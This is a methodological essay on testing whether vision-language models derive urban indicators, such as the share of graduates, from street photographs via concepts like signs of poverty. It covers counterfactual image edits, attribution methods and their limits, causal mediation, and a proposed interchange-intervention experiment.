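Software can check where an edit changed the image. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a procedure that outlines the target object and accepts an edit only if it changes enough inside the outline and little outside it. Chen and colleagues similarly measured an average difference of 0.141 inside the face region and 0.022 outside it. But their edits also altered the facial expression in about 12% of the images, which a check on location would miss.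 When they repeated the analysis of perceived safety without those images, the pattern of preferences stayed nearly the same.

In Tan's study of repeated photographs, saving the same picture at a slightly different JPEG quality, a change too small to see, shifted the scores by 0.52 points on average. Changing the order of the questions shifted them by 0.53. Both shifts are larger than the average effect of redevelopment, but random shifts like these partly cancel when researchers average over many photographs. If they are roughly normal, an average shift of 0.53 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.66, which leaves an uncertainty of about 0.07 in the average over 100 photographs.

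Errors that an image editor introduces into every picture don't average out. Tan also degraded photographs with artificial fog, rain and other defects, and where the models responded clearly, they almost always scored the street as worse-looking. An editor that slightly blurs every picture could therefore make any edit seem to lower a district's wealth. Unrealistic images may also be harder for models to judge. *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (2025) reports a modest but consistent drop in performance on photorealistic synthetic scenes.

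One way to separate the effect of the windows from the effect of editing is to edit in both directions. Suppose repairing broken windows raises the estimated share of graduates by 0.06, while breaking intact ones lowers it by 0.10. If editing has the same effect both times, that effect is −0.02 and the effect of the windows is 0.08. Another way is to use a sham edit, which passes the photograph through the editor without changing its content.

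The editor also has to fill the gap left by a removed object with a made-up background, which may be a tidy wall or a shabby one. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) addresses this by repeating its object removals with a second editor of a very different design, and the main result held with both. For street photographs, different results from the two editors would suggest that the estimate depended on what they filled in.

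A model may also fail to notice an edit. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models answered yes/no questions about familiar subjects, such as whether an animal had four legs. They were always right about the original pictures, but on altered versions, such as an animal with five legs, their average accuracy across all seven subjects was 25%. If a model's estimate doesn't change after the windows are repaired, the model may have missed the repair. Showing it both versions and asking for the difference is a useful but imperfect check. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that side-by-side comparison usually helped models with edited images.

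A harder problem is deciding what should stay the same. In real streets, features are causally linked, so an owner who repairs the windows may also repaint the façade. Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, prove that photographs and labels alone don't determine how an image would look if one feature had been different, because they don't reveal these causal links. To test the multi-level hypothesis, however, researchers need an image in which the windows are intact and the paint is still peeling, even if such streets are rare and repainting the façade too might be more realistic.

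If the editor changes the windows and also repaints the façade, the street shows fewer signs of poverty for two reasons, but a researcher would attribute the whole effect to the windows. Some edits change the concept by definition. "Surface cleaning" in Tang and Law's list is an instruction to make the street look better maintained, which is already a high-level concept. The hypothesis predicts that changing the windows will change the judgment of poverty, so that change is acceptable, but the edit must not affect the judgment in any other way.

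### Two features, four versions

Testing edits one at a time, as Tang and Law did, can't show how features combine. A factorial set can. It contains four versions of the same street: one with neither feature, one with broken windows, one with litter and one with both. The interaction is

I = Y(both) − Y(windows) − Y(litter) + Y(neither)

where Y is the model's estimate. Suppose the estimated share of graduates is 0.50 with neither, 0.44 with broken windows, 0.47 with litter and 0.36 with both. The separate effects add up to a drop of 0.09, but the actual drop is 0.14, so I is −0.05. Chen and colleagues' images already have this structure, with race and gender in place of windows and litter.

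Factorial sets take a lot of work. Each needs three valid edits, and at Tang and Law's pass rate of 71%, only about 36% of sets would be usable if the failures were independent. The version with neither feature should also go through the editor, so that all four versions contain the editor's artefacts. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a single effect takes about twice as many sets, because the interaction combines four noisy estimates instead of two. In *CityLens*, the researcher would also have to edit several of a district's ten street photographs. Changes large enough to see from above, such as a new row of trees, would have to appear in the satellite image too.

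An interaction rules out the simplest separate-cues account, in which each feature adds a fixed amount, and leaves no obvious way to divide the effect between the two cues. An interaction would make sense if one broken window could be an accident but broken windows and litter together meant neglect. But it doesn't prove that the model has a concept of neglect, because a model could also produce an interaction by adding up separate cues and then compressing the total to keep its answer between 0 and 1. The absence of an interaction doesn't count against a concept either, because a judgment of poverty could be a weighted sum of features, which has no interaction.

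A second indicator, such as house prices, can help test whether broken windows and litter affect the model's estimates only through a single judgment of poverty. A researcher could add litter until it lowers the estimated share of graduates by exactly as much as the broken windows do. If both features work only through that judgment, and the estimated share of graduates falls steadily as the judgment gets worse, then the model must rate the two edited streets as equally poor. It should therefore give them the same house-price estimate, even if the relation between poverty and prices is far from linear. If the windows lower the house-price estimate much more than the litter does, the model must be using another concept or linking the features to prices more directly.

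## Why a prediction is hard to attribute to one visual factor

Even a clean edit of one feature doesn't show how much of an estimate is due to that feature. In stating their hypothesis, Liu and colleagues find it difficult to "isolate a single visual factor as the dominant predictor" of an indicator as abstract as the share of residents with a bachelor's degree, because signs of poverty, commercial activity and the condition of the infrastructure all contribute.

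"Dominant predictor" could mean the factor most closely associated with education in real districts, or the factor that a particular model relies on most. Trees might be the best visible predictor of education in San Francisco even if a model bases its estimates mostly on parked cars. The LASSO regression in *CityLens* can help identify the first kind of factor, and editing photographs can help identify the second. Neither method shows whether planting trees would raise the share of graduates.

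### Cues that occur together

Old façades, litter and a lack of trees often appear on the same streets, so a regression has trouble dividing the credit among them. Suppose broken windows and litter have a correlation of ρ across districts. Compared with uncorrelated features, the variance of each weight grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

When two features have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of their weights is 5.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so the weights vary about 2.3 times as much from sample to sample. One sample of districts might give weights of −0.08 for windows and −0.02 for litter, and another −0.03 and −0.07. Both regressions make the same prediction for a street with both problems, because the weights add up to −0.10 each time. But windows appear to matter most in the first sample and litter in the second.

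Researchers often check for this overlap with the variance inflation factor, which extends the formula to more than two features. *Do Street View Imagery and Public Participation GIS align* (2025), a study of what makes places attractive, found no feature with a factor above 10 and concluded that the overlap was not significant. A limit of 10 is lenient, since a weight with that factor is about three times as uncertain as it would be without the overlap.

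LASSO also tends to keep one of several strongly correlated features and set the weights of the others to zero, so a zero weight for litter may only mean that broken windows already supplied the same information. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) treat this tendency as a strict rule in *The Attribution Impossibility*, but in practice LASSO can keep two features that are only moderately correlated.

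Caraker and colleagues also prove a more general result about ranking features by importance. Two models trained on the same data from different random starting points can predict equally well, even though one relies more on windows and the other more on litter. A single ranking that puts either feature first is wrong about one of the models. So no ranking can be correct for every model, stay the same across models and decide between every pair of features at once. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68%. They recommend averaging each feature's importance over at least 25 retrained models, which makes the ranking stable but produces ties between interchangeable features.

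The theorem allows a correct ranking for one fixed model, but it makes general claims about vision-language models risky. A model fine-tuned on *CityLens* data could depend mainly on windows after one training run and mainly on litter after another, with the same R² both times.

### Substitute and joint cues

Editing photographs breaks the correlation between cues, but the effect of an edit can depend on which other cues are present. Suppose a model gives a poverty score of 6 to a street with both broken windows and litter, and 0 to a street with neither. Either cue alone might be enough for a score of 6, or the score might stay at 0 unless both are present.

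The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, is a common way to divide such a score. It adds the cues one at a time in every possible order, and credits each cue with the average amount by which it raises the score:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the score when only the cues in the set S are present, and n is the number of cues. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out cue i, including the empty one. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the cues in S come before i. With two cues there are only two orders, so the formula becomes

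φ(windows) = ½ [v(windows) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(litter)]

For substitute cues, this gives ½ (6 − 0) + ½ (6 − 6) = 3. For joint cues, it gives ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (6 − 0) = 3. Litter also gets 3 in both cases.

| | Substitute cues | Joint cues |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each cue | 3 | 3 |
| Drop in score when one of two cues is removed | 0 | 6 |
| Rise in score when one cue is added to a clean street | 6 | 0 |
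| Drop in score when both cues are removed | 6 | 6 |

The Shapley values are correct as averages, but they can't be used to predict what happens if somebody clears the litter. Removing one cue at a time is also misleading. If the cues are substitutes, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so neither appears to matter. With joint cues, each removal lowers the score by 6, and the two effects add up to 12, twice the entire score. A factorial set of edits, which tests every combination of the cues, would distinguish the cases because the interaction is −6 for substitutes and +6 for joint cues.

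Many researchers use SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for a trained model's features. The results describe that model, so they can change with the type of regression even when the data stay the same. *URBAN-SPIN* (2026) related the features of 116 street segments to people's experience of cycling there. When the researchers applied SHAP to a random forest, imageability (roughly, how memorable a place looks) was among the three most important features for every outcome. In a linear regression, its weights were negative or negligible. A random forest can represent curves and interactions that a linear regression misses, so each result may accurately describe its own model.

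### The same cue in different cities

The effect of a cue can also depend on its surroundings. In *Do Street View Imagery and Public Participation GIS align*, places with more visible sky were generally less attractive, often because they were open or undeveloped land on the edge of a city. But sky could also make a place more attractive, depending on the greenery and buildings around it.

Differences between countries raise the same problem on a larger scale. *View from the street imaging poverty and wealth around the world*, an article from the American health research institute NIEHS, describes work on street photographs by Esra Suel and colleagues. The researchers warn that a program that has learned the signs of wealth in one country may not suit another.

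An average over cities can hide differences between them. If adding trees raises a model's estimate of the share of graduates by 0.05 in one city and lowers it by 0.05 in another, the average effect is zero, even though the model uses trees in both. A difference like this may be why Tang and Law's edits raised safety scores in Santiago but not in Abuja, although the edits also varied from scene to scene.

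The GDP predictions in *CityLens* varied widely between cities, with an R² of 0.399 in the Global North and 0.168 in the Global South. Liu and colleagues suggest that a street's appearance is a weaker guide to economic activity where rich and poor people live side by side. But they also mention low-quality or sparse street photographs, which would lower the score even if each visual cue meant the same thing everywhere.

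### A concept without a fixed boundary

Greenery and vehicles are fairly easy to define, but "signs of poverty" has no agreed definition, so any measure of it depends partly on what the researcher chooses to count.

One prompt in *From Pixels to Urban Policy-Intelligence* makes such choices explicit. It gives GPT-4o lists of visible signs of deprivation on façades and in the surroundings, and instructs it to estimate the share of households below the federal poverty threshold. The model must first choose a band, such as "low" for 0.20 to 0.40 or "moderate" for 0.40 to 0.60, and then a number within it. A place where nearly a fifth of households are poor still counts as "very low". The model may answer 0.00 only if both lists are empty.

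How researchers define a concept can determine whether a result supports the multi-level hypothesis. Suppose removing graffiti raises a model's estimate of the share of graduates by 0.04. A researcher who counts graffiti as a sign of poverty may find that the whole effect passes through the concept of poverty. Another who studies the same model but counts only the condition of buildings may find that the effect bypasses that concept. Researchers can reduce this problem by fixing the definition before the experiment and repeating the analysis with several reasonable alternatives.

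### Heat maps

A heat map colours each part of an image by how important that part supposedly was for the answer, so researchers don't need to define features in advance. Many heat maps use gradients, which measure how much the answer would change if a pixel changed slightly. Others use attention weights.

Some early methods for explaining predictions produced convincing heat maps that had little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output layer. This should change any heat map that reflects what the network has learned. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same. Some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without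 any training.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared classifiers trained on correct labels with classifiers trained on shuffled ones. Some saliency methods highlighted plausible parts of the image even for the classifiers trained on shuffled labels. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that some of the failures may be due to the test tasks rather than the methods. Passing these checks is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong places.

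Newer tests compare heat maps with the effect of hiding parts of the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, did this for chest X-rays. One of their models, MedGemma-4B, has a SigLIP encoder and 256 visual tokens, like Gemma-3-4B. They covered each of 256 patches in turn and recorded

δ = m(original) − m(patch covered)

where m is the model's margin in favour of its answer. If attention marks what matters, patches with high attention should have a high δ. In the base version of MedGemma, the rank correlation was −0.098, and in the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B it was −0.117. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, did no better on MedGemma. On a second dataset, the correlation for attention was slightly positive, at 0.061, so attention doesn't reliably point away from the important patches either.

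They also tested two ordinary X-ray classifiers, whose heat maps matched radiologists' outlines significantly better than chance. This shows that a heat map can find the relevant part of an X-ray, but not that covering one patch at a time measures importance well. If several patches contain the same evidence, covering any one of them may have no effect, as with the substitute cues above.

*AnswerMap* (2026) addresses this weakness by testing whether a part of the image is enough by itself. It cuts the image into rows and columns, shows the model each strip alone, and asks a yes/no question about whether a named thing is there. A cell's importance is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability for its column. The researchers then blanked out the highest-scoring eighth of each image. With Qwen3-VL-4B, this changed 53.4% of previously correct answers to questions about text in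 photographs. The figure was 48.8% when they chose the area by covering cells one at a time, 18.8% by attention, and 8.2% at random.

This method is better suited to finding one object than to judging poverty. If there is litter at the bottom left of an image and a broken window at the top right, multiplying row scores by column scores also marks the other two corners. A researcher would also have to ask about signs of poverty in every strip, which could introduce a concept the model wouldn't otherwise have used. If two cues suggest poverty only when they appear together, no strip containing just one of them would get a high score.

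Attention maps can show which image regions a prediction depends on in a narrow test. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), masking the regions that a specially trained model attended to lowered its accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5% on V\* Bench, a test of finding small details in images. Masking the same number of random regions lowered it by only 6.1 percentage points. Answers on this test usually depend on one small area, unlike judgments about a whole district.

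A map that passes such a test may still be of little use for judging whether an answer is right. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.001) between how concentrated a model's attention was and whether its answer was correct. Yet masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points.

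Even a perfect heat map would show only which part of the picture influenced the prediction, not which feature of that part mattered. If it highlights a façade, the model may have responded to the peeling paint, the architectural style or the number of storeys.

### What attributions cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem goes beyond poorly designed methods. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's answer for an input and its average answer over a baseline:

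Σ φ(j) = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Attributions that add up to the change in a model's score from a baseline don't necessarily show how the score would respond to a small change in a feature. Suppose two models score streets for poverty using only the amount of litter, from 0 to 1, and both give the baseline, a litter-free street, a score of 0. Model A's score rises steadily with litter, reaching 3 at 0.5. Model B's score rises to 4 at 0.4, then falls to 3 at 0.5 and keeps falling. Since litter is the only feature, a complete attribution method must give it an attribution of 3 in both models for a street at 0.5, even though a little more litter would raise A's score and lower B's.

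Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two kinds of local behaviour that a user might want to tell apart, provided the models are flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are. For any test based only on the attributions, they prove that

sensitivity ≤ 1 − specificity

The guaranteed rate of correct detections can't exceed the worst-case rate of false alarms, so the guarantee is no better than guessing. This is a worst-case result, so an attribution may still be informative about a particular trained network.

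Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, then used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. But the features in the image tests were single pixels, so the results may not carry over to features as large as a façade or a row of trees.

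One solution is to attribute the prediction to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that separate attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proves a positive result for grouped attributions. In the earlier example, windows and litter together would get 6 whether they were substitutes or joint cues, and removing both would lower the score by 6. However, the grouped attribution doesn't measure the contribution of windows alone.

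### A stated change against a stated baseline

Attribution can still be useful if researchers replace "How important are the windows?" with a question about a specific change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend exactly this: define the task, then run the model on many altered inputs. For a single feature, they prove that n random queries can detect whether the model responds to it with

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

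and no false alarms. Here ε is the smallest effect worth detecting, δ is the range of feature values to search, and L is a limit on how quickly the output can change. The limit matters because an effect of size ε can't then be confined to a tiny part of the range. If each query has a 10% chance of finding the effect, 22 queries find it about 90% of the time. The cost grows quickly with more features. In their example with ten pixels, reaching 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

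Photographs of streets require fewer but more expensive changes, because each edit has to look real. With valid edits, researchers can answer questions such as these:

- Does repairing the broken windows in this photograph change this model's estimate if the litter stays?
- Does breaking the windows on an otherwise clean street change it?
- Does removing windows and litter as cues have an effect together, even if removing either one alone has none?
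- What is the average effect of repairing the windows on a given set of streets in San Francisco?

Any question about how much broken windows affect a prediction has to specify what the street is compared with. Comparing it with the same street after its windows are repaired isolates their effect, but comparing it with an average street in San Francisco also includes the effects of differences in trees, traffic and architecture. If the effect of the windows depends on the litter, no experiment can determine what share of an estimate of 0.40 is due to the windows. The Shapley value assigns a share only by adopting a rule for dividing their joint effect.

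In their pilot, Tang and Law compare every edit with the same unedited photograph, and they warn that even if several edits to a scene each succeed, their effects may not add up. In 24 of the 50 scenes, more than one edit raised the safety score by over 0.1 points. This count is rough, because artefacts from the image editor could easily shift a score by that much.

A dominant factor could still exist in a limited sense. If repairing windows changed a model's estimates for a set of streets more than any other edit on a list, regardless of which other cues were present, windows would be dominant for that model, those streets and that list of edits. But the ranking would also depend on the size of each edit, and one repaired window and one added tree have no common unit of size.

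## A combined test on street photographs

Editing a photograph can show that façades affect a model's estimate, but not how. A probe can find a judgment of poverty in the hidden states even if the model never uses it. Replacing that judgment can show that the estimate responds to it, but not that the model derived it from façades. The model's written reasoning can mention poverty even when the estimate depends on the city's name.

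Because these methods have different weaknesses, one experiment could combine them. Researchers would edit a district's photographs so that the façades look repaired, then check whether the model's internal representation of poverty changes. They would then restore that representation to its original value and measure how much of the change in the model's estimate remains. Nobody appears to have done this with street photographs, so the design below is a proposal built from published methods.

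### Total, direct and mediated effects

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a change into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that doesn't. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis. Because these two effects oppose each other, the pill's total effect on thrombosis could be close to zero even if its direct effect is harmful.

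For the street photographs, let x be the originals and x′ the versions with repaired façades. The "signs of poverty" component of the hidden states has the value m when the model processes x, and m′ when it processes x′. Y(x′, m) is the estimate for the repaired photographs when researchers hold the component at its earlier value. Then

total effect = Y(x′, m′) − Y(x, m)

direct effect = Y(x′, m) − Y(x, m)

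mediated effect = Y(x′, m′) − Y(x′, m)

In an invented example, repairing the façades raises the estimated share of graduates from 0.30 to 0.38, but only to 0.32 if researchers hold the poverty component at its earlier value. The total effect is 0.08, the direct effect is 0.02 and the mediated effect is 0.06, or 75% of the total. The direct effect bypasses the poverty component, but it could still pass through another concept, such as commercial activity.

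In medicine, such effects are hard to measure because, as Pearl notes, researchers can rarely test the same person with and without a treatment. With a model, researchers can run both versions of a street photograph from the same starting state. They can also overwrite one component and leave the rest unchanged, as Huang and Wang did with flags.

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of mediation analysis on language models to a 2020 study of bias by Vig and colleagues. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) treats an unstated intermediate concept as the mediator.

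Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, used the method on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5. They compared photographs of an object with versions from which software had erased it. For 50 such pairs, they copied the output of one attention head (one of several units that work in parallel within a layer) from the run with the object into the run without it. The mediation fraction is the share of the object's effect on the answer that copying the head's output restores.

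Most heads had fractions near zero, a few had large ones, and some had negative ones because patching them made the right answer less likely. Only one or two of the ten most important heads for recognising an object were also among the top ten for locating it. Yet disabling the recognition heads also made the models much worse at locating objects. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the models first identify an object and then find its boundaries. The multi-level hypothesis proposes a similar dependence between judgments of poverty and education.

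### When the routes interact

The figure of 75% can be misleading if the effect of the poverty component depends on the façades. To find out, researchers need a fourth run, in which the model processes the original photographs with the component from the repaired ones. Without an interaction, the four estimates would be:

| | Component from original photographs | Component from repaired photographs |
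|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Repaired photographs | 0.32 | 0.38 |

The new component adds 0.06 in both rows. But suppose the fourth run gives 0.31 instead of 0.36, perhaps because a favourable judgment of poverty has little effect on the model's output while the façades are crumbling. The component then adds only 0.01 with the original photographs, so the mediated share is 12.5% by one calculation and 75% by the other. The interaction is 0.38 − 0.32 − 0.31 + 0.30 = 0.05, which is more than half of the total effect and can't be attributed to either route alone.

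Pearl describes an extreme case in which a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. Giving the drug while keeping aspirin at its earlier level of zero does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero by Pearl's definition, even though a patient who gets both recovers.

Published definitions differ on whether the indirect effect includes the interaction. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" measures the effect of changing the mediator and leaving everything else as it was, which is 0.01 in the street example. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) uses the same name for a quantity that includes the interaction, which is 0.06. Schaumlöffel and colleagues' mediation fraction follows Pearl's definition, since they patched the run without the object. Researchers who test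 the multi-level hypothesis should therefore publish all four estimates instead of a single share.

With several concepts, Rountree and colleagues use the decomposition

total = direct + Σ mediated(j) + interaction

where j runs over the concepts. They built networks with a concept bottleneck for flying, driving and recognising birds, so the direct effect is zero by design. An ordinary vision-language model has no bottleneck, and researchers have to measure its direct effect.

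### Swapping judgments between streets

Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a component, but it doesn't establish that the component works like a judgment of poverty. Causal abstraction tests this by comparing the network with a simple algorithm that might describe it.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. The network might first compute x + y and then add z. For the input (1, 2, 3), this algorithm gives 3 + 3 = 6. If we replace its intermediate sum with the one from (4, 5, 6), it gives 9 + 3 = 12. To test whether the network works this way, researchers choose a place in it that might hold the sum. They copy the hidden state there from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3), which is called an interchange intervention. If the network also answers 12, and its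 answers match the algorithm's for every pair of inputs, that place stores x + y and the network uses it.

Real networks match the algorithm only partly. Geiger and colleagues tested two networks on a difficult task about the logical relation between sentences. BERT got 88% right and an older type of network got 46%. They took 1,000 sentence pairs, ran up to a million swaps for each place in the network, and looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap gave the result the algorithm predicted. These sets were substantial for BERT and much smaller for the other network. Probes could recover the relation between two phrases from almost every place tested in BERT, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in only a few places.

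Later work often reports interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of analysing language models, treats this accuracy as a measure of how well the algorithm describes the model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies causal abstraction to how Llama reasons about concepts that repeat in a cycle, like the days of the week.

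For the street test, the algorithm would compute poverty from features such as façades and litter, and then compute the share of graduates from poverty and any other concepts. Suppose the repair lowers the poverty component from 6 to 4, and each point of poverty lowers the estimate by 0.03. Suppose also that another street in the same city has sound façades but so much litter that its poverty component is also 4. Copying that component into the run with the original photographs should raise the estimate from 0.30 to 0.36, as copying the repaired street's component does.

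If the component is a single direction, this result is guaranteed, because its value is one number, and a 4 is the same whichever photograph it comes from. The swap is a test only if the component has several directions, as Huang and Wang's did. One direction might then record litter and another façades, so copying them from the littered street could have a different effect.

Because the estimate is a number, researchers would have to decide in advance how close it must come to the prediction, for example within 0.02. They should also count only swaps that ought to change the estimate noticeably, as Geiger and colleagues did in part of their analysis. Otherwise a model that ignored the component would score well on pairs of equally poor streets. The inserted values should come from actual runs of the model. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that considering only values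 the model itself produces may be more natural for neural networks.

### Finding the poverty component

The hardest step is finding the part of the hidden states that represents poverty. People could compare pairs of unedited photographs from the same city and choose the street that looks poorer. Averaging the differences between the hidden states for the two photographs in each pair gives a direction, as in Song and colleagues' experiments with coloured shapes. Researchers should not train the direction to change the model's estimates of education, since trained directions can exaggerate an effect.

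In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) found directions this way in six models, including Gemma-3-4B, using 100 image pairs per concept. They added each direction to the hidden states at one layer and checked whether the model then mentioned the concept. At the best layer, the model did so 58.7% of the time for objects such as cats and 75.4% for emotions, but only 25.3% for abstract concepts such as justice. The effect was concentrated in a few layers for objects but spread over many for abstract concepts. A single direction at a single layer may therefore miss much of a judgment like "signs of poverty". The result for emotions is more encouraging, since judging happiness in a photograph also depends on several visible cues.

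To check whether they have found enough of the concept, researchers can ask the model directly how poor the street looks on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose the repair lowers its answer from 6 to 4. If holding the component fixed brings the answer back to about 6, the component covers the concept well. If the answer stays at 4, the researchers have missed most of the concept and shouldn't go on to the question about graduates.

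The component may also contain too much. Suppose the model has no judgment of poverty, only separate records of façades and litter along perpendicular directions. Improving the façades by one unit raises the estimated share of graduates by 0.08, and reducing litter by one unit raises it by 0.04. A poverty direction based on human ratings might weight the two equally. The repair changes the records by (1, 0). Holding the poverty direction fixed removes (0.5, 0.5) from this change and leaves (0.5, −0.5), so the estimate rises by

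0.5 × 0.08 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02

The mediated share is 75%, as in the mediation example, although the model has no concept of poverty. But here the intervention has also undone half of the façade repair in the model's records and added litter that isn't in the photographs. Probes for façades and litter would reveal this. Researchers can avoid the problem by using only the part of the poverty direction that is perpendicular to the directions for the individual features. If the model stores a separate judgment of poverty, some of that judgment should remain in the perpendicular part.

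### What the rival accounts predict

The table shows how each account would apply to the main example if that account were the whole explanation, assuming that the poverty component doesn't include the records of individual features.

| Account | Estimate after repair | After repair, poverty held fixed | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-level hypothesis | 0.38 | 0.30 | The façade record stays at "repaired" |
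| Separate cues | 0.38 | 0.38 | Each indicator can weight façades differently |
| Overall image statistics | About 0.30 | About 0.30 | Strong blur changes little |
| Concept in the encoder's output | 0.38 | 0.30 | The component has already changed when the visual tokens enter the decoder |
| Place recognition | 0.30, unless the street now resembles another place | The same as without holding it | The estimate follows the city's name |
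| First impression | 0.38 if the street now looks less poor | 0.30 | The façade record changes back too |

A result of 0.32 would suggest a mixture, in which most of the effect passes through the judgment of poverty. Three accounts predict 0.30, so the mediated share alone cannot distinguish them.

To distinguish the multi-level hypothesis from a first impression, researchers also have to test whether the features produce the concept. In the run with the repaired photographs, they would restore only the façade record to its earlier value, in layers before the poverty component changes. If the multi-level hypothesis is right, the component should return from 4 to 6 and the estimate should fall. If the component stays at 4, the model must have reached that judgment in another way, and the façade record accompanies the judgment without causing it.

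### The design

The test needs models with public weights, because researchers have to change the models' hidden states. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B are good candidates, since they come from different families and other researchers have already studied their internal workings. Each model should answer with only a number, and the prompt should leave out the *CityLens* list of things to consider.

All the photographs in one analysis, including those that supply replacement components, should come from the same city. Otherwise a swap could transfer information about the city along with the judgment of poverty. San Francisco, New York and Chicago are possible choices because *CityLens* has education data for American census tracts. The estimates don't have to be accurate, but they should depend on the photographs, so researchers should first check that using another district's images changes the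 estimates.

Each district needs its original photographs, a version with repaired façades and a version with a sham edit, all of which have passed validity checks. The versions should have the same dimensions so that each token position in one run corresponds to the same position in the others. Zhou and colleagues did this by placing their paired images on identical canvases. Some districts with sound façades should get the opposite edit, which adds damage. People who haven't seen the originals should rate how poor the edited streets look, to confirm that the repairs change perceived poverty.

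Valid façade repairs may be hard to produce in large numbers. Only four of the 177 valid edits in Tang and Law's pilot were façade repairs, although their system may have proposed few of them. If the effect varies between districts with a standard deviation of 0.10, an average over 100 districts has a standard error of 0.01. That is enough to detect a total effect of 0.08, but barely enough to distinguish a direct effect of 0.02 from zero. With 400 districts, the standard error would be 0.005.

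The mediated share should be the average mediated effect divided by the average total effect. Averaging the shares of individual districts would be unreliable because a share can become extreme when the total effect is near zero. For example, a district with a total effect of 0.001 and a direct effect of 0.021 has a mediated share of −2,000%.

Several controls would help rule out other explanations. The table shows what should happen in the main example if the hypothesis is right.

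| Control | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Sham edit | The estimate stays at about 0.30 |
| Repair, with a random direction held fixed | It still rises to about 0.38 |
| Repair, with an irrelevant concept such as "sunny weather" held fixed | It still rises to about 0.38 |
| Original photographs, with the poverty component of an equally poor street | It stays at about 0.30 |
| Prompt without the city's name, or with another city's name | The starting estimate may change, but the repair still adds about 0.08 |

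In a space of 2,560 dimensions, a random direction captures almost none of the difference between two hidden states, so holding it fixed would change almost nothing and the control would always succeed. Researchers should choose random directions along which the two runs differ about as much as they do along the poverty direction. If the image editor brightens every façade, the weather control, which holds "sunny weather" fixed, may reveal that the model responded to the light.

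A model may recognise the city without its name, so researchers should also ask the model where each photograph was taken. They should separately analyse the pairs in which the repair changes the model's answer to that question.

The test should repeat the same interventions for house prices, violent crime and building height. If the poverty component represents a general judgment of poverty, changing it should affect the estimates of house prices and violent crime as well as education. It should have little effect on estimated building height, which is directly visible in the photographs. If the estimated height also changes considerably, the component probably contains information about the type of building.

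If the model writes out its reasoning, the test could treat that text as an additional mediator. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026), another language model rewrote the intermediate text to lead to a wrong conclusion, which strongly affected the final answers. To test the judgment of poverty alone, researchers would change only the sentence that states it.

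### Results that would refute the hypothesis

Researchers should publish their predictions before running the test. Liu and colleagues don't specify how much of an effect has to pass through high-level concepts, so researchers would have to choose a threshold. They could require the mediated share to be above 50% by both calculations, and below 10% for the random directions and the irrelevant concept. They should also name the concepts in advance, such as signs of poverty, commercial activity and infrastructure quality.

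Provided that the repair has a clear total effect and the components pass the check with direct questions, these results would count against the hypothesis:

- The estimate rises to about 0.38 even when researchers hold all the listed concepts fixed at once. The effect then bypasses every measured concept.
- The poverty component stays at its new value when researchers restore the old façade record. The model then doesn't derive its judgment of poverty from that record.
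- Poverty components from littered streets and from streets with damaged façades have different effects on the estimate, although the model rates the streets as equally poor.

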